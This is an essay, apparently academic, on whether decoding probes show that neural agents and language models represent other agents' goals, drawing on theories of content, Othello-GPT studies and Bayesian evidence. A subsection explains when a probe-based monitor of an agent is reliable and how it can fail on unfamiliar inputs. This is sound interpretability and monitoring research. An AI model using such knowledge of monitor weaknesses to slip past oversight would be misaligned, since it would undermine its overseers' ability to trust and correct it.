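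The landmark agents' task function is presumably to cover the landmarks without colliding. Over the rest of the episode, an agent does well if it avoids the landmark where its partner will end up, and the partner's current position matters mainly because it helps predict that destination. The state described earlier always indicates the partner's nearest landmark, and it correlates less strongly with the partner's destination. But the correlation with the destination explains the agent's success more directly. On Shea's theory, the state therefore plausibly means that the partner will end up at landmark 1, and it is wrong when the partner only passes by.

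Other theories based on function can give a different answer. A toad catches flies with the help of perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On Karen Neander's theory, as described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), these states represent such objects because their function is to respond to them. Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises what the rest of the toad needs from these states, which suggests that they represent food. By the same reasoning, the landmark agent's state would represent the partner's position on Neander's theory and its destination on Millikan's. Neither edits nor new situations could decide between these theories, because both can fit the same facts about what the state responds to and what it causes.

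Neither theory implies that the state represents the partner's goal rather than its destination, because the reward depends on where the agents are, not on what they were aiming for. Training could give a state the function of tracking goals if the task made the partner's goal matter separately from where it ends up. For example, the agent could be rewarded for opening a gate that keeps the partner from the landmark it is trying to reach.

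Theories based on function also exclude information that is only a by-product. In its simplest form, training changes each weight *w* in proportion to its effect on the expected reward *J*:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}$$

where *α* sets the size of the step. Recall the invented network in which a hidden unit copies the partner's goal but has no outgoing connections. The weights leading into that unit can't affect the reward, so the change is always zero. If the unit copies the goal, that is an accident of the network's initial weights, and the unit has no function.

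The kitchen agents that trained with a single partner are a more realistic case. Their memory carried information about new partners' speeds, although differences in speed had never affected their reward. Their memory represents speed by Onoo and colleagues' definition, but probably not on Shea's theory. On that theory, it may still represent the recent events from which the probe decoded the speed.

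To show that a decoded state has a function, researchers need evidence about training as well as about the finished agent. They could save copies of a landmark agent throughout training, remove the state from each copy and measure how much reward the agent lost. If removing the state never changed the reward, training is very unlikely to have preserved it because of the information it carries.

Making content depend on history creates a problem, however. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the question of whether a system with the right internal organisation but the wrong history could have genuine content. Suppose someone filled a network with random weights that happened to match those of a trained landmark agent. It would pass every behavioural and interventional test that the trained agent passed, yet on a strictly historical theory its states would represent nothing.

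Learning can provide a suitable history without resembling evolution in every respect. Mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction that reduces errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because both processes give a system something like a goal and a standard of normal performance. Harding sees a complication for language models, which first learn to predict text and are then trained on other objectives. It is unclear which stage fixes their functions. The landmark agents avoid this problem because they had one reward throughout.

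### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, doubts that most of the states researchers call representations deserve the name. He compares them to the solid sphere that, in Ptolemy's astronomy, kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus made the sphere unnecessary by having the Earth spin while the stars stayed still, but astronomers kept it for some time. Ramsey thinks that representations had a real explanatory role in older theories, which treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. He argues that newer theories, including those based on neural networks, have mostly kept the word where nothing plays that role. He complains that it now often means little more than an inner or causally relevant state, so a theory of the mind without representations has become almost inconceivable.

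Under Ramsey's job description challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation must say what it does in the system that makes it one, beyond responding to something and having effects. For example, the firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, the gun can't fire without the pin, and a designer put it there to fire the cartridge. Yet we can fully explain how the gun works without saying that the pin represents anything. The pin is only a relay, and Ramsey thinks the same of many "receptors", states that respond reliably to a particular condition and trigger something else.

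A landmark agent's hidden state could be a relay of this kind. The partner's approach to landmark 1 puts the state into a certain pattern, and the pattern sends the agent to landmark 2. If editing the pattern sent the agent elsewhere, that would confirm the state's causal role, which Ramsey doesn't dispute. Showing that the state connects many kinds of evidence to many kinds of behaviour might strengthen the case for representation, since the pin does only one thing, although a relay can also have many inputs and outputs.

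### Receptors and maps

Ramsey does accept structural representations, which work like maps. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a standard definition. Take a set of internal states and a relation *V* between them, and a set of things in the world and a relation *H* between those. The two sets correspond if some function *f* pairs each state with a thing so that, for all states *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ,

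$$V(v_i,v_j)\iff H\big(f(v_i),f(v_j)\big)$$

On a map with north at the top, for example, one city's dot is to the left of another's exactly when the first city is west of the second. A set of states is a structural representation only if such a correspondence also helps the system succeed at some task.

The philosophers Alex Morgan (2014) and Marco Facchin (2021) objected that receptors can also meet such definitions of structural representation. Artiga illustrates the objection with a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound arrives. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "50 times as fast" between the cell's two states then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times the frequency" between the two kinds of sound. The cricket escapes from bats because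 the states and sounds match up, so a simple on-off switch counts as a structural representation under these definitions.

Morgan and Facchin drew opposite conclusions from this. Morgan allowed that both kinds of state might be genuine representations, but argued that even plants have them, so they can't be distinctive of minds. On this view, a landmark agent's goal state could be a representation without being a mental one. Facchin kept Ramsey's view that receptors are mere relays and concluded that structural representations are too, so being map-like wouldn't be enough to make a structure in the agent a representation.

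Artiga thinks the two sides probably mean different things by "using" a structure. The cricket uses each state of the cell separately. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe also uses the relations between the dots to work out how the cities are connected and how far apart they are. If a structural representation requires a system to use such relations, the cricket's cell doesn't qualify, because the cricket doesn't compare "on" with "off" to learn how ultrasound compares with other noise.

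If the landmark agent uses its decoded state at all, the state easily qualifies in the weaker sense, because it has a pattern for each landmark. To qualify in the stronger sense, the agent would have to use relations between its states. Suppose activity along one direction rises with partner A's distance from landmark 1, and activity along another rises in the same way with partner B's. The agent could compare the two to predict which partner will get there first. If it does, adding the same amount to both should leave its behaviour unchanged, and swapping them should make it act as though the other partner were closer. The Sokoban agent seems a better candidate, because its memory is laid out like the board and a route appears there as a chain of neighbouring squares, although this maps the agent's own plan rather than another agent's goal.

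Artiga doubts that stricter definitions will save the special status of structural representations. One could also require the structure to be rich, or require the system to use it offline, when the things it corresponds to are absent. But then these features, rather than the correspondence, might provide the explanation. The landmark agents have no memory, so they couldn't meet the offline requirement anyway.

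### If the state is the agent's own plan

Most of these accounts concern states that describe the world, but the state a probe reads may be part of the agent's own plan. A description that doesn't fit the world is wrong, whereas a plan to go to landmark 2 is only unfulfilled until the agent gets there. Yetman explicitly excludes such plan states from the account. Harding's misrepresentation criterion doesn't fit them easily either, since an agent can give up a plan without having been mistaken about anything.

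The job description challenge is at least as difficult for these states, which Ward calls directive, because every state on the way to a movement helps to cause that movement. One way to meet the challenge is to show that the state specifies an outcome the agent can reach by different routes. For example, a researcher could set the agent's plan to landmark 2 and then block its path. If the agent goes around the obstacle, the state may stand for the landmark. If it keeps accelerating in the same direction, the state is closer to a motor command.

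Passing this test would make the state a representation of the agent's own goal, not its partner's. If the probe could still predict the partner's destination from the state, the researcher would be inferring the partner's goal from the agent's plan, an inference the agent itself need not make.

### Content as an explanatory gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan questions whether there is always a further fact about content for these theories to describe. In her view, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes and how it does so. The content we ordinarily assign to the system's states, such as an edge or a predator, belongs to a gloss on that theory, which researchers add to explain how computing the function helps the system in its usual surroundings.

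For the landmark agent, the theory proper would describe how the hidden units combine coordinates. The gloss would be that the result represents where the agent's partner is going. Given 14 weather measurements instead, the same network would compute the same function, but describing its states in terms of partners would make no sense. On this view, a researcher may call the decoded state a representation of the partner's destination to explain how the agent finds a free landmark, and a colleague with another purpose may describe the same state in terms of position.

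On Egan's view, some descriptions of what a state represents are still better than others. A state that has no effect on the agent's choices can't help to explain them, so describing it as a representation would be pointless. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for evidence of use. But while Shea holds that training and the agent's task can settle what a used state represents, Egan holds that they constrain the description, which also depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

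### Five conditions and a language model that plays Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each of several theories of representation, without choosing between the theories, and argue that language models satisfy every condition. The conditions are that internal states carry information, have causal effects, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

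Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without receiving the rules or seeing a board. Probes applied to its activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. They consider the objection that a probe might recover the moves from the activity and compute the board from them, having learned the rules during its own training. This objection fails because, when researchers changed the activity to indicate a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board, even where those moves were illegal on the real one. The model also played legally in games that began with an opening left out of its training.

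The evidence for the other conditions comes largely from different models. For reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-4, like people, considered both why someone made an object and its physical features when judging whether it counted as a mop. For structure, they cite one in which GPT-3 was given the names and numerical codes of reds and could then name blues from their codes. For selection, they appeal to training in general.

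Together, this evidence may support the claim that language models have representations, but it doesn't show that any single state meets all five conditions. The GPT-4 experiment and the main colour experiment tested only the models' answers, so they don't identify a state. The researchers who ran the GPT-4 experiment declined to conclude that the model builds causal models of objects. A claim that a particular state represents a partner's goal needs evidence about that state. For the landmark agents, researchers have such evidence only for the information condition, though reward plausibly shaped the state.

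A state that met all five conditions could represent where the agent's partner is going without the agent having any beliefs about its partner. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive.

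## What decoding contributes to explaining the mechanism

A researcher can use a decoding result without settling what a landmark agent's hidden state represents. The result might help to predict what the agent will do, to show how it could find a free landmark, or to show how it actually finds one. Decoding supports the first two uses much more readily than the third.

### Prediction and two kinds of explanation

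A model can predict something accurately without explaining it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) points out that Ptolemy's models predict the planets' paths across the sky but don't explain them. A machine made of Tinkertoys can play tic-tac-toe, but its gears don't explain how people play.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a modern version of the planetary example. Two systems learned to predict the position of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. One fitted curves to the planet's longitude and latitude over time. The other adjusted the parameters of an elliptical orbit and derived the positions from it. Both predicted with some success, but only the second contained anything corresponding to the orbit. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at about 0.096, close to the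 modern value of 0.093. However, Freeborn had built in the assumption that the orbit was an ellipse, so the system did not discover this. Someone who trains a probe makes a similar choice when deciding which labels to use.

A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce some behaviour, and a how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does produce it. According to Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, models provide evidence for both kinds of claim. There are several ways a landmark agent could possibly work:

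- It predicts where both partners will end up and takes the landmark that is left.
- It takes the nearest landmark that no partner is closer to.
- It heads for a favourite landmark and changes course only if another agent gets in the way.

Decoding supports the possibility of the prediction mechanism, because an agent can't act on information that its hidden layers lack. But the other two mechanisms remain possible. An agent that only compared distances would need information about positions, and that information might be enough for the probe to succeed.

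In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, Verreault-Julien (2023) argues that a model can be accurate about both a phenomenon and what is supposed to explain it, and still provide only a possible explanation. A landmark agent may take the free landmark, and its hidden activity may carry information about its partners' destinations, even though the agent takes that landmark for some other reason.

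How-possibly explanations can also be too easy to produce. If they are valuable because we can't rule them out, then the less we know, the more of them we have. *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) discusses this paradox. The prediction mechanism was possible in the sense that we couldn't rule it out, even before anyone probed the landmark agents. The probe tested one of the mechanism's requirements, that the hidden activity carry information about destinations in a form the next layer could easily use.

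### When a decoder is good enough for monitoring

Someone who wants a warning before an agent does something harmful may not need an explanation. A monitor can read a state that has no effect on the agent's behaviour, as long as the state reliably accompanies that behaviour. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity from the brain area that produces the decision spreads to a second area that plays no part in it. A researcher could predict the decision from the second area, even though altering that area would not change what the person does.

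Such a decoder is good enough if it makes few enough errors under the conditions in which people will rely on it. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose an agent is about to collide in 2% of the moments a monitor checks, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The monitor is right about 95% of the time, but only about 27% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only slows the agent down, but not if it shuts down a factory. The warning also has to come early enough. In the driving experiment it came too late, because the probe's signal became strong only in the last second before a collision. The monitor should also predict collisions better than someone could by watching the agent move.

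A decoder that meets all these conditions may still fail on new kinds of input. Pohl and colleagues imagine a kind of apple that tends to be ripe when red and unripe when green. A decoder could predict the ripeness of these apples from a brain response that depends only on colour. That decoder will make mistakes on another kind of apple that can be green when ripe. Testing it on held-out apples of the original kind would not reveal this weakness, because colour still predicts ripeness in them. To reveal it, the researcher has to vary colour and ripeness independently.

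Evidence that the network uses a decoded state gives some reason to trust a monitor that predicts the agent's own actions from that state, even on unusual inputs. Suppose the monitor reads the state that determines which landmark the agent chooses. If an unusual input puts the agent into the wrong state, the agent will tend to act on that state, so the monitor will still predict the action. If the monitor reads a by-product instead, a new input can change the by-product without changing the action, which can make the prediction wrong. Even a monitor that reads the right state can fail, since an unfamiliar input may also cause other parts of the network to affect the action.

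### Brain scans and seven language models

The probes discussed so far predict labels that researchers chose. Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, instead predicted the internal states of neural networks from human brain activity. They used existing scans of people reading 384 sentences. They also gave the sentences to seven language models, each of which turned a sentence into a list of numbers. The models had learned quite different tasks:

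- predicting which words occur together
- predicting neighbouring text
- judging whether one sentence follows logically from another
- recognising how sentences connect in a discourse
- translating English into French
- matching captions to images
- classifying film reviews as positive or negative

For each person and model, Gauthier and Ivanova used ridge regression to fit a linear decoder that predicted the model's numbers from the scans. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close the model's numbers for each sentence were to the prediction. A perfect decoder would put the correct sentence at rank 0, and guessing would put it at 192 on average. Decoding did better than guessing for six of the seven models, all except the one for film reviews. The best average rank was about 100, and the top four models did not differ significantly.

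Gauthier and Ivanova conclude that successful decoding leaves open which task the brain is performing and by what mechanism. It does not show, for example, that the readers were translating the sentences into French and matching them to pictures at the same time. The models' internal states had a good deal in common, especially among the top four, so the decoders could succeed by picking up what the models shared.

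The method did distinguish between some models, since the translation and captioning models did worse than the top four. But even this difference is weak evidence about the brain's task. The designers of the top four wanted sentence descriptions useful for many purposes, so these models may have kept more information about each sentence.

Gauthier and Ivanova argue that a claim that a neural state represents something is incomplete without an account of what produces the state, which later processes use it, and what they use it for. They cite an earlier study of vision as a better approach. The study predicted brain activity from the outputs of filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations. Researchers already believed that the early visual cortex used such filters, so the study's success supported a specific account of how the brain produces its response to an image.

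Researchers know exactly what produces the hidden state in the landmark agents, unlike in the brain, because they know the agents' reward and can read the weights that turn observations into hidden activity. But they don't know what uses that state. The lookback study traced both in a language model, from the words that supply the labels to the later step that uses them.

Gauthier and Ivanova also recommend measuring how much of the activity a proposed set of features explains, which decoding doesn't do. Pohl and colleagues distinguish the two measurements as sensitivity and specificity. If *s* is the feature and *r* the internal response, then

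$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

Suppose a hidden state has 12 equally likely patterns, four for each of three destinations. A decoder that can use all the patterns will predict the destination perfectly, so sensitivity is 1. But the state's entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, and the destination accounts for only 1.58 of them, so specificity is 0.44. More than half of the variation is unrelated to the destination, and the agent could be using that part instead.

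### How much a decoding result should change our minds

Decoding a partner's goal from a network can be evidence that the network uses that goal, though it isn't proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often decoding would succeed if the network used the goal than if it did not. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Let *U* be the hypothesis that the network uses the partner's goal, and suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 for *U*. Decoding (*D*) succeeds with probability 0.95 if *U* is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second number is high because hidden layers contain a lot of information that the network may never use. By Bayes' theorem, success gives

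$$P(U\mid D)=\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}\approx0.61$$

If decoding fails, the corresponding probabilities are 0.05 and 0.4, and the result is

$$P(U\mid \text{not }D)=\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}\approx0.11$$

On these assumptions, failing to decode the goal should change our minds much more than succeeding. If decoding succeeds, the researcher can then edit the decoded goal. The effect is selective if the agent switches to the landmark that matches the edited goal and random edits don't cause the same switch. A selective effect has a probability of 0.9 if the network uses the goal and 0.1 if it doesn't. The table shows how the probability that the network uses the goal changes.

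| Result | Probability that the network uses the goal |
|---|---|
| No experiment yet | 0.50 |
| Decoding fails | 0.11 |
| Decoding succeeds | 0.61 |
| Decoding succeeds, and the edit has a selective effect | 0.93 |
| Decoding succeeds, but the edit has no selective effect | 0.15 |

The selective effect is strong evidence because it would rarely occur if the network didn't use the goal. Someone who accepts the decoder's dictum in effect believes that decoding, too, would rarely succeed in that case. If decoding succeeded only 5% of the time when the network didn't use the goal, success would raise the probability that the network uses it to 0.95. Better controls can lower the figure of 0.6 by excluding probes that succeed for uninteresting reasons, but a probe that decodes an unused copy of the goal would pass them all.

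The calculation also assumes that, once we know whether the network uses the goal, the decoding result doesn't change how likely the intervention is to work. That is doubtful when the researcher edits the direction found by the probe, because a badly fitted probe can spoil both experiments.

Failure to decode a goal is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it if the probe assumes the wrong format. Pohl and colleagues stress that a decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in a state. Suppose a hidden unit is at 0 when the partner heads for landmark 1 and at either −1 or 1, equally often, when it heads for landmark 2. No single threshold separates the two goals, but two units in the next layer could separate them, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones. If networks often stored goals like this, the chance of successful decoding when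 the network uses the goal might be only 0.65. A failure would then lower the probability that the network uses the goal from 0.5 to just 0.47.

Labels can cause the same problem. The first study to probe Othello-GPT, the language model that plays Othello, labelled each square as black, white or empty and relied on nonlinear probes. As Freeborn recounts, Nanda later found that linear probes could recover the board accurately if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of colours. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, and a weighted sum of the two can't express that combination. Someone who tried only linear probes with colour labels might have wrongly concluded that the model had no usable record of the board.

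A how-actually explanation must specify what a state does, not only show that the network uses it. Pohl and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers stimulated the brains of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Stimulating area MT changed the direction the monkeys reported, while stimulating area LIP changed how quickly they reported a particular direction. This suggests that MT carries information about the motion itself and LIP about how strong the evidence for a direction is. Decoding the direction from both areas would not have shown that difference.

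### Explaining without a definition

These calculations don't depend on calling the state a representation, which raises the question of what the word adds. The philosopher Robert Cummins described relying on mental content in a theory without explaining what it is as taking out "a kind of explanatory loan". He thought such theories would be ill founded if nobody could give a satisfactory account of mental representation. Ramsey's job description challenge raises the related worry that, if we already know what causes a hidden state and what the state causes, calling it a representation without defining the term seems to add nothing to the causal explanation.

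In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that the concept of representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Richmond thinks we can say this about what the concept contributes without first defining representation. Philosophers usually look for a definition because they assume that explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special property to part of the brain.

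Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. If they treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s, they can propose that it adds numbers and look for circuits that carry out the steps of addition. They are then using arithmetic as a model of the computer's causal structure. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, in a similar way. They describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion.

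A researcher could likewise treat a landmark agent's first hidden layer as recording where each partner is going, and the second as selecting the remaining landmark. Treating the layers this way suggests which parts of the network to examine and what editing them should do. Richmond thinks this approach has little benefit for a simple device such as Watt's governor, because we can understand the device directly.

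Richmond calls this approach "methodological nominalism" because it leaves open whether there is a property of being a representation. Similarly, an ecologist can explain a change in the number of fish by a decline in the number of trees, even though biologists tend to agree that neither "fish" nor "tree" names a well-defined category.

Some descriptions are still better than others. Some activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, correlates both with where a mouse is and with the direction in which it intends to turn. But mice tend to move to one side before turning, which accounts for the correlation with intended direction. Richmond therefore thinks researchers should model the activity as representing location. Researchers face a similar choice between a partner's position and its goal when modeling the landmark agents. On Richmond's view, they should choose the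 description that gives the better causal model, so decoding alone would not justify the choice.

Richmond's account explains why scientists find the concept of representation useful, but the critic also has a point. If the causal structure fully produces the behaviour, then talk of representation helps researchers find and describe that structure but doesn't add another cause. Richmond can accept this, since explanations are partly meant to help people understand a system. The lack of a definition becomes a problem when someone uses the word "representation" to claim more than the causal model contains. For example, a model of how the agent avoids occupied landmarks may describe a state as representing the partner's goal, but this doesn't imply that the agent attributes a mind to its partner.

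### What probes and interventions support together

Freeborn also sets aside the general question of what makes an internal state about something, but offers conditions for understanding, which comes in degrees. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without merely memorising examples, if stable rules connect the model to the thing, and if the system can use the model to derive the property at least approximately. In the Othello case, the stable rules include those that turn moves into inputs and outputs into predicted moves.

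A probe that an investigator trains afterwards can provide evidence of what the internal model contains, but it isn't part of the system's own ability. It would become part of that ability if engineers built it into the system so that its output regularly guided what the system did. A monitor whose warnings only a person reads would still be separate from the system.

Freeborn holds that probes are mainly evidence that information is present, and interventions are mainly evidence that behaviour depends on it. Othello-GPT has both kinds of evidence. Probes recovered the board from its activity but failed on a network with random weights, which suggests that the model had learned something about the board. Edits to its activity worked even for boards that no legal game could have produced. The researchers needed the probe to know which edit corresponded to which board, and they needed the edits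 to rule out that the model made no use of the decoded board. From this evidence, and from the model's legal play in games left out of its training, Freeborn concludes that it has some understanding of Othello.

The evidence from new games matters because a network can give the same answers by different mechanisms. Freeborn trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 60% of the possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, apparently because it had partly memorised the answers. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply, and its outputs showed a regular pattern that fits a general rule. A probe for the correct answer would probably have succeeded on the training pairs before and after the change.

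Freeborn's test for memorisation is whether a system's predictions remain stable when irrelevant features change. For the landmark agents, one such feature is the order in which the observation lists the partners. The agents trained without shuffling this order could rely on it, so their success with familiar partners is poor evidence that they understood anything about where other agents were going.

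Even a system that passes such tests may lack a unified mechanism. Freeborn proposes that deep learning systems often have "fractured" understanding, a collection of rules that each work in some situations. For example, one study found that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics, rather than by memorising answers or following a general method. Similarly, a landmark agent might use its partner's destination when both are equally close to a landmark, and follow a fixed preference the rest of the time. A probe could decode the destination in every episode, but editing the network's encoding of it would change the agent's choice only in the first case. A researcher who averaged over all episodes would find a small effect and might wrongly conclude that the mechanism hardly matters in any of them.
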